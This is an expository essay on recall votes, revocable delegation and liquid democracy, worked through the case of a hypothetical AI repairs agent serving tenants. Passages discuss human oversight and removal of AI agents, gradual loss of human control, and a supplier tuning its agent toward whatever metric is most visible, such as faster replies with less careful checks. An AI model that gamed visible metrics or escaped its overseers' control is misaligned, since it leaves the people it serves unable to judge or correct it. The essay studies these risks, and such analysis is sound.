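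Taiwan's rule avoids this problem by counting only the votes for removal. In 2020 Han Kuo-yu, the mayor of Kaohsiung, asked his supporters to stay at home. He was still removed, because 939,090 people voted against him, far more than the required quarter of registered voters. That was also more than the 892,545 who had elected him, so the result would have met the stricter test that Russia's Constitutional Court set in 2002. The court held that at least as many people must vote for a recall as voted to elect the official. Otherwise, it reasoned, the people who lost the election could overturn it.

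### What recall elections have produced

In the recall election of 14 September 2021, about 62 per cent of voters chose to keep Newsom, almost exactly the share he had won in 2018. The election cost about $200 million, and he would have faced the voters anyway 14 months later. Organisers made 179 attempts to recall state officials in California between 1913 and 2021, but only 11 reached the ballot and six succeeded. One of the six replaced Governor Gray Davis with Arnold Schwarzenegger in 2003. LAist's *California voters overhaul recall elections, pass Democratic-backed Prop 5* (2026) reports that voters have since approved changes to the process.

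Taiwan tried recall on a much larger scale in 2025. The Democratic Progressive Party had won the presidency the year before but lost its majority in the legislature. Civic groups, with the party's support, collected enough signatures to force votes on 31 legislators from the main opposition party, the Kuomintang. Voters kept 24 of them on 26 July and the other seven on 23 August. Petitions against legislators from the president's party never reached a vote. The legislators had taken office in February 2024, so even with a short period for collecting signatures, the first votes came almost 18 months into a four-year term.

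Peru has by far the longest record of recall votes. Welp (2017), in *Recall Referendums in Peru*, counts more than 5,000 votes against officials in 747 municipalities between 1997 and 2013, or 45.5 per cent of the country's municipalities. More than 90 per cent of the votes took place in communities with fewer than 5,000 registered voters. The numbers fell sharply after the law changed in 2015. In 2017 there were 27 votes, and 13 succeeded.

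For many years, nobody in Colombia managed to remove an official by recall. Welp reports that low turnout invalidated all 33 recall votes held up to the time she wrote. Organisers then needed signatures equal to 40 per cent of the votes the mayor had won, and the turnout requirement was higher than it is now. After the country relaxed both rules, Tasco became the first town to remove its mayor, in July 2018.

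Recall is more routine in American local government. The Venice Commission cites a count of 150 attempts in 17 states in 2011, which removed 75 officials, mostly mayors. Ballotpedia (2019) found 151 efforts in 2019 against 234 officials, 71 of whom faced a vote.

### Whether recalls remove bad officials or unpopular ones

These numbers cannot show whether the officials who lost their posts deserved it. A better test is whether poor performance makes a recall more likely. Most of the research on this comes from Peru, which has held enough recall votes to study.

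Welp found that Peruvians were no more dissatisfied than people in the other Andean countries, who had similar views of their governments and of corruption. She favours the explanation that recall gave defeated politicians a second chance. Peruvian parties were weak and short-lived, and if voters removed more than a third of a council, the law required a new election for the vacant seats. In 2012, 22 per cent of the people who promoted recalls had run and lost in the previous election. Welp expects the share would be much higher if it included candidates from earlier elections and people acting on a candidate's behalf.

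Haman (2021), in *Recall Elections*, tested this with a statistical analysis of Peruvian municipalities up to 2013. Recall votes were more common where the last election had been close and where more residents belonged to a political party. Once a vote was under way, the mayor was more likely to lose if the organiser had political experience. Haman found no effect of the mayor's performance at either stage. He also cites a 2019 study by Holland and Incio, who measured performance differently. They too found that good performance did not prevent a recall from starting, but in their data it made voters less likely to remove the mayor.

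The two studies agree that organisers did not single out the worst mayors, but disagree about whether voters corrected for this. If Holland and Incio are right, voters can often recognise a good mayor even when the people who started the recall are acting out of ambition. If Haman is right, the vote reveals little about a mayor's performance, and its result depends more on how well the opposition is organised.

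Opposition politicians are prominent in Colombian recalls too. Welp and Milanese (2018), in *Playing by the rules of the game*, studied 107 attempts to start a recall in the first half of 2017. Vandamme cites their finding that at least 60 per cent of those who start recalls belong to opposition parties. But Welp and Milanese attribute the recalls mainly to individual political leaders rather than particular parties, so this looks more like personal rivalry than party strategy.

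A recall can be justified even when the politician behind it has bad motives, since a rival may have good reason to look for real failures. Some recalls also follow events that would make any voter doubt an official. In 2010, 21 people died and 500 were injured at the Love Parade, a music festival in the German city of Duisburg. The state changed its law the next year so that citizens could start a recall, and in 2012 Duisburg's voters removed their mayor. Even so, the vote could not establish how far the mayor was personally to blame.

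A competing supplier might seek to have an AI agent recalled, much as a defeated candidate might with an elected representative. If the tenants can replace their repairs agent by petition, a company that lost the contract could pay people to go door to door collecting complaints. The complaints might be true, but the tenants would hear them because the company wanted the business, not because the agent was worse than most.

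### How judges sentenced under threat of recall

Recall may also change the behaviour of officials who never lose their posts, and some of the best evidence comes from a case in California. In June 2016 Aaron Persky, a judge in Santa Clara County, sentenced Brock Turner, a Stanford student, to six months in jail for sexually assaulting an unconscious woman. Prosecutors had asked for six years. Campaigners announced that they would try to recall Persky. The state commission that disciplines judges cleared him of misconduct that December, but voters removed him in June 2018.

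Sanford Gordon and Sidak Yntiso (2022), in *Incentive Effects of Recall Elections*, examined how other judges responded. They compared sentences in six California counties just before and just after the campaign was announced, and found a sudden jump of roughly 30 per cent. If nothing else changed at that moment, the jump suggests that judges were reacting to the campaign. Further tests suggested that the change came from judges, not prosecutors. Existing racial disparities in sentencing did not narrow.

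The campaign began amid national outrage over Turner's sentence, so the study cannot fully separate fear of recall from a response to the outrage. It covers only six of California's 58 counties, and its comparison around a single date is better at detecting an immediate reaction than a lasting one. It also cannot show whether the earlier sentences were too short or the later ones too long. But neither the people who received longer sentences nor most of the judges had anything to do with Turner's case. The threat of recall changed decisions two years before anyone voted, which is hard to reconcile with the Venice Commission's view of recall as an occasional corrective.

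The company that supplies the repairs agent may worry about losing the contract, even though the agent itself will not worry about its career. After a recall campaign at one housing association, the supplier could adjust the model for all its customers. If the campaign was about slow replies, every landlord's agent might start replying faster and perhaps check less carefully whether repairs were done properly. Like the judges, the supplier would have reason to improve whatever the public can see most easily.

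### A recall procedure for 1,000 tenants

Suppose the tenants live in eight blocks of 125 and send in about 2,000 repair requests a year. They could adopt these rules. Organisers may give any reason for a recall, and the board may publish a reply. Organisers can start collecting signatures once the agent has been working for 60 days, and they have 30 days to collect 150. Two weeks later, all the tenants can vote. The agent is removed if a majority of those voting, and at least 250 tenants, vote to remove it. The board then has a week to shut it down. If the recall fails, nobody can start another for six months.

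The threshold of 150 means that one block cannot force a vote alone, because even if every tenant in it signs, at least 25 people elsewhere must sign too. This prevents one building from forcing a vote on the agent every time the lift breaks down, but it also makes the procedure nearly useless for a small group. If the agent mishandles requests from 40 tenants who do not speak English well, they will need 110 neighbours to sign over a problem those neighbours have never had.

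The agent gets sixty days, much less than the year that most governments allow a mayor, because it makes decisions much faster. By then it will have handled about 330 requests, enough for a pattern to appear in the records. But at least two thirds of the tenants will not have asked it for anything, so most of those who can sign and vote will have to rely on what others tell them.

| Stage | Length | Days a fault has lasted, if it began on the first day | Days a fault has lasted, if it began after the waiting period |
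|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 60 days | 60 | 0 |
| Collecting signatures | Up to 30 days | 90 | 30 |
| Notice and vote | 14 days | 104 | 44 |
| Shutdown by the board | Up to 7 days | 111 | 51 |

An agent faulty from the start could therefore stay in place for 111 days and handle about 610 requests. If the fault appeared later and tenants noticed it at once, the agent would still stay for 51 days and handle about 280 requests. The tenants could shorten the first case by a month by letting organisers collect signatures during the waiting period. If 150 tenants signed online in a single day, removal after the waiting period would take about three weeks. Most of that time is for hearing both sides and voting, and the tenants could not shorten it much without weakening the vote.

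The people most likely to use the procedure are those who never wanted the agent. If the general meeting adopted it by 600 votes to 400, the losing side would have enough people to force a vote as soon as the waiting period ended. If turnout was low, they could also win that vote by, for example, 260 to 240, and so remove an agent that 600 people had chosen. The Russian court's test would prevent this by requiring 600 votes for removal, but then even a badly faulty agent would survive unless turnout was very high. The threshold of 250 leaves some risk of a partisan recall in exchange for a realistic chance of removing a bad agent.

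Unlike a mayor, an AI agent may change every few weeks, when the supplier updates its model. If each update counted as a new agent, the board could keep restarting the waiting period and prevent any recall from beginning, so the 60 days should run from the date when the tenants first got an agent. But the six-month pause after a failed recall should not protect a replacement model, because the tenants voted to keep the agent they knew.

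For urgent faults, the tenants could let a smaller group, say 50, suspend the agent's power to pay contractors until the vote. The agent could still rank requests, and a member of staff would approve payments. This would limit the damage during those 51 days but would also let 5 per cent of the tenants slow down everyone's repairs.

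## The case for delegation that each person can withdraw at any time

Under the tenants' recall procedure, a tenant who loses confidence in the repairs agent needs 149 neighbours to sign a petition before a recall vote can be held. Liquid democracy requires no petition or majority, because each person takes back only their own vote. Someone who dislikes how her proxy voted on Monday can cast her own vote on Tuesday, and the proxy still votes for everyone else who delegated to them.

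Advocates also say delegation helps people who cannot judge an issue themselves. A tenant who cannot tell whether a heating contract is fair can let a neighbour who used to install boilers vote for her, so she only has to judge the neighbour. If she knows nobody like that, she can lend her vote to a friend who does, and the friend can pass it on.

### From Dodgson to LiquidFeedback

Charles Dodgson, the mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, had part of the idea in 1884. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) recounts that he wanted to let elected candidates pass their votes on to other candidates, though voters would not control these transfers. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock suggested that citizens could either vote on laws from home or choose a representative who would cast one vote for each supporter. Two years later the economist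 James Miller proposed electronic voting with proxies that people could withdraw at any time. The computer scientist Bryan Ford adapted the idea to the internet in the early 2000s. In *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020), he presents it as a way to come close to direct democracy while allowing for people's limited time and attention.

According to *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026), the system's basic features include letting voters choose different proxies for different topics, letting proxies pass votes on, and letting voters withdraw their delegation instantly. Nitsche helped develop LiquidFeedback, the best-known software for this kind of voting, so the paper is an advocate's account.

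In LiquidFeedback, a member can name one proxy for everything, another for a policy area such as transport, and a third for a single issue. The most specific choice applies. If the member votes directly, the software suspends the delegation for that vote and restores it afterwards, so members can vote on one question without dismissing their proxy. Grossi and Nitsche reserve withdrawal for members who have lost confidence in their proxy.

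### An example with seven members

In a group of seven people, members B, C and D delegate their votes to A, E delegates to D, and F and G cast their own. E's vote passes through D to A, so A casts five of the seven votes and decides everything alone. D then withdraws the delegation to A.

| Member who votes | Votes before D withdraws | Votes after D withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (A, B, C, D, E) | 3 (A, B, C) |
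| D | 0 | 2 (D, E) |
| F | 1 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 1 |

A now needs one more vote to win, and D, F and G can defeat A by four to three if they agree. One person's decision has ended A's control of the group, without a campaign or a meeting. E's vote also moved, although E did nothing and may not have noticed. If E prefers A's judgement to D's, E now has to delegate to A directly.

If A misses a vote and nobody who delegated to A steps in, all five votes are lost. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) studies delegations that apply only when a member does not vote, and shows why members might deliberately delegate to each other. If A names B as a fallback while B still delegates to A, the five votes count as long as either of them votes.

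### When delegation makes a group less accurate

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, proved that a group does not always decide better when its less informed members follow its better informed ones. They considered questions with one right and one wrong answer, and gave each voter a fixed probability of choosing the right one. They also assumed that people delegate only to someone better informed than themselves, which favors delegation.

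Delegation can make a group less accurate, because a large group can be much more reliable than any of its members. If 101 people vote independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, since individual errors tend to cancel out. Now suppose one of them is an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, and the other 100 all delegate to her. Each has chosen a better judge, but the group's accuracy falls from about 98 to 80 per cent. If the others had been right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority would usually have been wrong and delegating would have helped a great deal.

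A member who knows only that an acquaintance is better informed cannot tell which of these groups she belongs to. Kahng and colleagues studied "local" rules, under which members decide by looking only at the people they know. They showed that, because of this limited knowledge, no local rule can both do better than direct voting in at least some cases and have losses in all other cases that shrink towards zero as the group grows. A rule that caps how many votes any one person collects can do both, but somebody must watch over the whole network and enforce the cap.

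Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, reached a more hopeful result by changing the assumptions. In their model, members can delegate to anyone in the group, so a few well-connected people are less likely to collect all the votes. They tried three patterns of behaviour:

- Every member is equally likely to delegate, and always picks someone more competent.
- Less competent members delegate more often, but pick a proxy at random.
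- Every member is equally likely to delegate, and more competent people have a somewhat better chance of being picked.

In all three patterns, large groups almost always avoid a harmful concentration of votes and can gain from delegating. The second is the most surprising, because members improve the result even though they recognise only their own ignorance.

The two papers are compatible. They differ on how people choose proxies, but in both, delegation does harm when too few people hold too many votes. Neither model includes the fact that real members can often see who is already popular. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, cite experiments in which visible popularity attracted further support, and therefore propose keeping delegations secret until the count.

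### People delegate more than they should

In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) tested how people delegate when they share a goal and know who the experts are. Participants guessed which of two boxes contained a prize. Each received a hint and was told how reliable it was. In groups of five, one expert had a hint that was right 70 per cent of the time, while the other hints' reliability varied between 50 and 70 per cent.

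The group's chance of being right depends on how many people delegate. If all five vote, theory predicts that they will be right 71.7 per cent of the time. If the four non-experts all delegate, the expert decides alone and is right 70 per cent of the time. The group does best, at 73.1 per cent, when non-experts delegate only if their hint is less than 54.3 per cent reliable, which is true for about a fifth of them. In groups of 15 with three experts, even fewer should delegate.

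Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as was optimal in theory. In three of four comparisons, their groups were right less often than they would have been by majority vote. These differences were small and not statistically significant, partly because the two methods usually gave the same answer. The researchers therefore simulated 100,000 repetitions of the experiment by drawing repeatedly from the recorded choices. When the methods disagreed in these simulations, majority voting was right more than two thirds of the time. The simulation makes the comparison more precise but still depends on the same participants, most of them students in New York.

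A second experiment used a task without stated odds. Participants watched moving dots for one second and judged whether the dots were drifting left or right. They could also delegate to people who had recently done well. Delegation again produced the least accurate group decisions.

Someone with a 55 per cent hint who sees an expert with a 70 per cent hint would be right to delegate if only the two of them were deciding. Her mistake is to overlook that others are making the same choice. When Mooers and colleagues offered abstention instead of delegation, participants used it about as often as theory recommends, and in the first experiment their groups did at least as well as they did by majority vote. A tenant who knows nothing about boilers might therefore help her neighbours more by not voting. But that holds only when everyone wants the same thing. If the tenants disagree about whose boiler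 to replace first, abstaining means giving up her own interests.

*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, the published version of Halpern and colleagues' paper, adds six experiments with more encouraging results. People who knew one another answered general-knowledge questions in groups and could choose each other as proxies. Mooers and colleagues note that votes tended to move towards more competent people without becoming too concentrated. But the groups did not answer significantly more questions correctly with delegation than by majority vote.

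### The German Pirate Party

The German Pirate Party adopted LiquidFeedback in 2010 to find out what its members thought of policy proposals. Kling and colleagues studied its records from August 2010 to November 2013, when the 13,836 registered users cast almost 500,000 votes and made 14,964 delegations. Most users received no delegations, but 38 received more than 100 each. One of these "super-voters" was a linguistics professor in Bamberg, whose vote, according to *Der Spiegel*, "was like a decree". The inequality in delegations grew over time, and members became less likely to delegate to each other.

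Delegation affected results less than this suggests. When Kling and colleagues subtracted the delegated votes, 84.9 per cent of results stayed the same. This method treats people who delegated as if they had not voted, so it does not show how they would have voted. Super-voters who could have overturned the other members' decision did so only about a third of the time. However, before delegating, members had agreed with their future proxies on only 61 per cent of proposals, compared with 51 per cent for two members picked at random.

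Grossi and Nitsche argue that counts of delegations exaggerate a proxy's power, because people who have delegated can still vote in person. If each member votes in person half the time, a vote one step away reaches the proxy with probability ½, and a vote two steps away with probability ¼. In the group of seven, A would then cast an average of 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ + ¼ = 2.75 votes, not five. But the Pirates' median user voted only eight times in all, while the party considered more than 6,500 proposals. If members vote in person one time in a hundred, A's average rises to 4.95.

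Kling and colleagues suggest that super-voters showed restraint partly because their votes were public and their followers could leave at once. If so, the possibility of withdrawal would influence even proxies who never lose a delegated vote, as its advocates hope. The evidence is thin, because the researchers plotted withdrawals over time but did not report how often they happened, so it is hard to know whether super-voters had much reason to fear losing votes. Many members who disliked the super-voters' influence responded by leaving the platform.

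### How often people withdraw in blockchain organisations

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are online groups that manage shared money and rules through software on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. Members usually have votes in proportion to the tokens they own. Many DAOs let members lend these votes to a proxy, and because the ledger records each delegation, researchers can see which members later change theirs.

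The clearest figures come from Cardano, a blockchain whose users vote on its rules and on spending from a common fund. Users can switch proxies for just the usual network fee, and the change takes effect within about five days. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) reports that 220,784 users delegated their votes between September 2024 and August 2025, and that 208,160 of them (94.3 per cent) never changed their first choice.

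Some of these users were surely satisfied, those who joined late had little time to change proxies, and many owned too few tokens to care. But *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* reports that people stayed even with proxies who had become inactive or no longer shared their views. Neither it nor the Pirate Party study gives a separate rate for these people, so nobody knows how many people abandon a proxy who has stopped voting. Cardano stops counting the votes a proxy holds if that proxy has not voted for about 100 days, so it does not rely on users to notice the inactivity.

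Inactive proxies are common elsewhere. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) found that very few proxies vote at Compound and Uniswap, two DAOs that run financial services, although those with more delegated votes take part more often. At two other DAOs, ENS and Gitcoin, many people became proxies when the organisation first gave out its tokens, and *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found that many of them do not participate.

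Votes also become concentrated in a few proxies. In March 2026 Cardano's ten largest proxies held 48.7 per cent of the active voting power, and the largest 50 held 84.8 per cent. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) examined 84 wallets that acted as proxies at Uniswap. On a typical day a wallet held no votes from others, but one reached almost 16 million. PolicyEd presents a study of more than 250,000 DAO voters. The researchers worry about such "superdelegates" even though people can take their votes back, and add that finding a well-informed proxy may be as hard as choosing a politician.

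*DAO Decentralization* (2023) makes the opposite case, arguing that members who never vote behave like one huge bloc, and that delegation breaks the bloc up by giving their votes to several active people. This spreads power as long as no proxy becomes too large. It is a fair defence of delegation but not of withdrawal, since the benefit comes when people first delegate and does not depend on anyone later withdrawing.

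Popular proxies also create a risk that ordinary members cannot quickly fix. In simulations by Li and Pournaras, 26 per cent of the votes were lost when the most popular proxies failed. The loss fell to 3 per cent when members could name backup proxies and leave a ballot of their own in case all their proxies failed. Once set up, these backups protect even members who stop monitoring their proxies, which the right to withdraw cannot do.

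### AI systems as voting proxies

An AI proxy could remove the problem of inactivity, because software can read and vote on every proposal. By 2025 a few developers had tried the idea. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) looked at 750 blockchain projects with a usable description and found ten that presented AI agents as participants in governance. One was Governatooorr, an agent made by Autonolas that acts as a delegate. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), the AI agent of another project, Ailve DAO, manages and votes on proposals and can also pay out money.

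There is little research on AI proxies that vote on a member's behalf. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 academic papers on AI agents and blockchains and found only isolated studies of AI in governance. Researchers could test a proxy by comparing its votes with the outcomes of past proposals. A close match would reassure a member who usually agrees with the majority, but not one who usually disagrees, since she wants a proxy that votes as she would. It also would not show that the proxy judged well, because the human voters may have been wrong.

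A shared AI proxy that casts 300 members' votes the same way is a super-voter, just as a human delegate with 300 votes would be. If each member instead gives the AI system their own instructions, it can vote yes for some and no for others, so the votes don't all follow one opinion. Members can also check whether their own proxy followed their instructions, at least on simple questions.

*Slaying the Dragon* warns that people who trust an AI agent too much may fail to notice when circumstances change, and that outsiders can learn to manipulate the agent. The first warning is worth taking seriously, because the Cardano figures show that people rarely reconsidered even human proxies. Cardano's safeguard, which applies after 100 days without a vote, would also miss a neglected AI agent, because the agent can go on voting automatically for years.

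### Rival proxies that run on the same model

Withdrawing a vote is useful if the next proxy decides differently. Suppose A and D, in the group of seven, both let AI systems choose how to vote, and both systems run on the same model. D's withdrawal still reduces A's total from five votes to three. But if the model misinterprets a proposal, A casts three votes for the wrong side and D casts two, so that side still gets five.

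Li and Pournaras point out this danger for people who delegate to the same model. An experiment in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) gives an idea of its size. They asked one small language model each of 12,032 exam questions 128 times and grouped the answers into 16 "voters". The best single voter answered 35.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and a majority vote of all 16 answered 40.7 per cent correctly. Letting the less certain voters delegate part of their weight to others raised this to 42.2 per cent.

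At least one of the 16 voters had the right answer on 44.7 per cent of questions. Someone who always knew which voter to follow could do no better, because all 16 were wrong on the rest. Competing products would probably differ more than these voters did, because their makers can give them different instructions and sources of information. A larger model would also make fewer mistakes. But a person who switches among proxies built on one model cannot escape the errors they all share.

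Shared errors also undermine the usual reason for delegating, which is that the proxy is right more often. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which everyone sees the same public report, which may be misleading, after delegating but before voting. For example, 1,000 tenants who ignore such reports and are right 60 per cent of the time might delegate to 100 AI proxies that rely on the report, with ten votes each. The proxies are right 95 per cent of the time when the report is accurate and 35 per cent when it is misleading. If both cases are equally likely, the proxies average 65 per cent, so each tenant seems to gain by delegating. Yet if the tenants voted themselves, their majority would almost always be right, while the proxies' majority would be wrong whenever the report was misleading, which is half the time.

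Gilbert and colleagues propose delegating only to people who are more reliable whether or not the report is accurate, though there may be few such people. Instant withdrawal is another remedy, because tenants could take back their votes once the report appears. But they would have to realise that the report is misleading, which is unlikely if they delegated because they could not judge the subject.

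Switching to a rival proxy built on the same model can still solve other problems. The first proxy's maker may have told it to favour a business partner, or may charge too much or mishandle private data, and a competitor may do none of these things. Withdrawal therefore works best against faults in how a company has set up and runs its proxy. If the fault is in the model, a member has to find a proxy that uses a different model, if any exists, or cast her own vote.

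### Which of the repairs agent's decisions tenants can divide

Each tenant can take back her own vote, but much of the repairs agent's authority does not divide so neatly.

| What the agent does | Can one tenant withdraw her share? | What happens to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Reads her calendar and uses her door code | Yes | Nothing changes for them |
| Chooses a decorator for her flat, if each tenant has a personal allowance | Yes, with the allowance | They may lose a small bulk discount |
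| Ranks all the tenants' requests | No, because there is one list | Each request that moves up pushes others down |
| Replaces a boiler that heats a block of 125 homes | No, because there is one boiler | All 125 households get the same boiler |
| Pays contractors from the association's account | No, because the rents are pooled | A payment binds them all |

Individual withdrawal suits the first two rows very well. A tenant who distrusts the agent can cancel its door code the same afternoon, though whether the software really loses access is a technical matter. If she is wrong to distrust it, only she is inconvenienced.

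The association could try to divide the list of requests too. Suppose 300 tenants move to a second agent, and the association's plumber makes ten visits a day, seven for the first agent's list and three for the second's. If nine homes on the first list lose their heating on a cold morning, two of them have to wait while the plumber fixes three dripping taps for people on the other list. To prevent this, someone has to compare requests across both lists, which brings back a single ranking that no tenant can leave.

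For decisions like these, tenants can divide only the vote on what the agent should do. They could use liquid democracy at the general meeting, with different proxies for heating, accessibility and the budget. This would help the 40 tenants who do not speak English well and whose requests the agent mishandles. Under the recall procedure, they needed 110 other signatures to force a vote. With liquid democracy, they can all lend their votes to one trusted neighbour, who then casts 41 votes including her own, and can move their votes the same day if she disappoints them. They still need a majority to change how the agent ranks requests, and they are bound by whatever ranking the majority chooses.

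The tenants could go further and hold a permanent vote on the agent itself. Each tenant's support would continue until she withdrew it, and the board would have to dismiss the agent as soon as fewer than 500 tenants supported it. That would remove the waiting period, the petition and the campaign. But if tenants behaved like Cardano's users, only 57 of the 1,000 would change their minds in eleven months. An agent that began with 600 supporters would still have at least 543, however badly it performed. The association could make support expire every year unless tenants renewed it, but then a good agent could be dismissed because 101 satisfied tenants forgot to renew.

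## Whether a right of recall is empty when its holder cannot judge

Imperative mandates, recall votes and revocable proxies all let people remove an agent, but somebody still has to decide when to do so. Tenants who cannot tell a good repairs agent from a bad one may keep the bad one or remove the good one. Sceptics conclude that these tenants' right of recall is only a formality. Defenders think the right protects tenants even if they use it poorly.

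### Three meanings of "cannot judge"

Suppose the agent replaces the boiler in one of the tenants' eight blocks. The tenants might not know three things, and each calls for a different remedy.

| What the tenants do not know | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | They never learn that it rejected a cheaper quote | Access to the records |
| Whether what it did was good | They have read both quotes but cannot tell which boiler would last longer | Advice from someone who understands boilers |
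| Whether another agent would do better | They know it chose badly, but a rival might have chosen the same boiler | A trial of several agents on the same jobs |

Mateescu wants users to be able to reconstruct what an AI agent did, under what authority and for what purpose, even if they do not understand how the software works. The tenants could find the rejected quote in such a record, but they would still have to find out whether the cheaper boiler was any good.

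### Voters who punish officials for bad luck

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Achen and Bartels argue that voters do not control public policy even indirectly. In their view, most voters, including well-informed ones, choose a party out of loyalty and social identity, then adjust their opinions and even their view of the facts to match. When the parties are evenly matched, the result often depends on something like a short economic upturn that the government did not cause.

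Achen and Bartels's best-known example comes from New Jersey, where sharks killed four people in the summer of 1916. They estimate that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points when he stood for re-election that November. They call this "blind retrospection": voters who suffer punish whoever is in office, without asking who caused the suffering.

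In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2016), Fowler and Hall checked this against all 97 recorded fatal attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. In their main test, the president's party lost half a percentage point in the county where an attack happened, too little to distinguish from chance. They also applied Achen and Bartels's method to almost 600 state elections in which no shark had attacked anyone. They found an effect as large as the one in New Jersey 32 per cent of the time. They found a statistically significant effect 27 per cent of the time, though chance alone should produce one only about 5 per cent of the time.

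Achen and Bartels replied that they would not expect a typical shark attack to affect an election, but that the 1916 attacks did because beach towns lost a lot of money and people explicitly blamed the president. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who reviewed the exchange in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water* (2019), found the evidence for any effect much weaker than Achen and Bartels had suggested, but he did not think their larger argument needed it. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* also distinguishes the shark evidence from the evidence on party loyalty, which is much stronger.

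Party loyalty is a serious problem for recall in politics but may matter less for an AI agent, because few tenants will feel that software belongs to their side. They may feel that way about the board members who chose it, though, and vote on the agent accordingly.

### What voters can learn from a disaster

Voters who remove an official after a disaster may have a good reason. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, point out that nobody can prevent a hurricane, but the damage depends partly on how well the government prepared. Voters may therefore learn from the damage that an official is less competent than they thought, and vote for someone else without blaming the official for the hurricane itself.

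In their model, the result voters see is (*q* − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup> plus luck, where *q* is the official's quality, *d* is the severity of the disaster, and *k* describes how the two combine. If *k* is 1, a disaster makes things worse by the same amount under good and bad officials. Voters can allow for that, so disasters should not affect elections. Suppose instead that *k* is ½ and that a good official has a quality of 25 and a bad one 16. In a normal year their results before luck are 5 and 4, and luck can easily hide the difference. In a disaster of severity 16 they are 3 and 0, so voters can tell the two officials apart more easily. If *k* is greater than 1, a disaster narrows the gap and makes officials harder to judge.

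Ashworth and colleagues see no general reason to assume that *k* is 1, so a fall in support after a disaster does not by itself show that voters are irrational. Researchers would also need to know what voters expected of the candidates beforehand and how much good preparation limits the damage.

The same uncertainty would arise if the tenants removed their agent after a week of hard frost. They might have been angry about the cold, or they might have discovered that the agent never had the boilers serviced. Someone who saw only the result of the vote could not tell which reason they had.

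### How a right could survive while its influence disappears

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their institutions without anyone seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because institutions depend on people, as a government needs the cooperation of taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They suspect that this dependence may matter more than voting. Their example is states funded by oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

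If AI systems did most of this work, elections could continue but matter less and less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Citizens would find the decisions harder to understand and criticise, and anyone reviewing an AI system's decision might need another AI system to do it.

Something similar could happen to the tenants. In the first year, the association's plumber and a retired heating engineer can tell them whether the agent's choices make sense. Five years later both have left, the board uses a second AI system to assess the first, and the tenants rely on that assessment when they vote. They still have the same right of recall, but that right may even do harm if it reassures them enough that they stop asking for an independent inspection.

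This outcome is a forecast, and people could still act to prevent it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Voters could interrupt that progress by restricting the use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such restrictions would last, because companies and states that keep people in charge would lose out to competitors that do not. Competitive pressure is weaker on a housing association, which could keep its plumber at a modest cost.

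### Pettit on freedom and uncontrolled power

Of the defenders' four arguments, the philosopher Philip Pettit's depends least on results. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* he argues that people can lack freedom even if nobody interferes with them. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only while the master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, which means living under someone who can interfere at will. On this view, a government cannot justify its power just by governing well.

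Pettit applies the idea to an imaginary state run by a robot that has no will of its own and is supposed to do whatever citizens want. He doubts that any robot could keep up with changes in society. Even if one could, he thinks citizens would need a way to decide whether to keep it, because otherwise later generations would be subject to the will of the people who installed it. The tenants would be in this position if the board gave them an excellent agent and no say over whether it stayed.

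Power does not dominate people who control how it is used. Pettit imagines someone who wants to stop taking expensive weekend trips and so gives a friend her passport, telling him to return it only at a week's notice. If she asks for it back on a Friday for that weekend and he refuses, he is following her instructions.

Whether a right of recall gives people this kind of control depends on how well it works. Pettit (2013), in the chapter *Democratic control*, says that people control a state only if their influence is individualized, unconditioned and efficacious. Roughly, each person must have a share in the influence, it must not depend on anyone's goodwill, and it must have a real effect. It must also push the state in a direction people find acceptable. The book, *On the People's Terms*, contrasts such influence with influence that is merely "wayward".

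Tenants who dismiss agents more or less at random have wayward influence. Their votes remove agents but do not bring repairs any closer to what the tenants want. Pettit's argument therefore cannot show that a badly used right of recall makes people free, although it shows that they are not free without some form of control.

How much the tenants' ignorance weakens their right of recall depends on what they do not know. If the agent uses their door codes while they are out and they cannot find out, it is acting on terms they never accepted. If they can see everything it does but know little about boilers, they can still stop whatever they dislike. They may end up with worse boilers, but Pettit asks for a direction that people accept, even if it is unwise. If they know the agent is bad but every alternative is just as bad, they are like citizens who are free to leave their country but can only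 move to another that would dominate them. Pettit does not think this freedom would help them.

Other philosophers reject parts of this account. *The Limits of Popular Control over Government* argues that popular control cannot prevent a government from dominating its citizens. Niko Kolodny objects to social inferiority rather than domination. His rival ideal is to have no other individual as master, and Pettit (2026) answers it in *Domination and Subordination*. On Kolodny's view, tenants might have little to fear from software, since it is nobody's social superior, but they could still object to a board member who controls it.

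### Whether poor judges can deter bad work

The threat of removal can change behaviour, as it seems to have done among the Californian judges who gave longer sentences after the campaign to recall Aaron Persky began. But the threat encourages good work only if bad work makes removal more likely.

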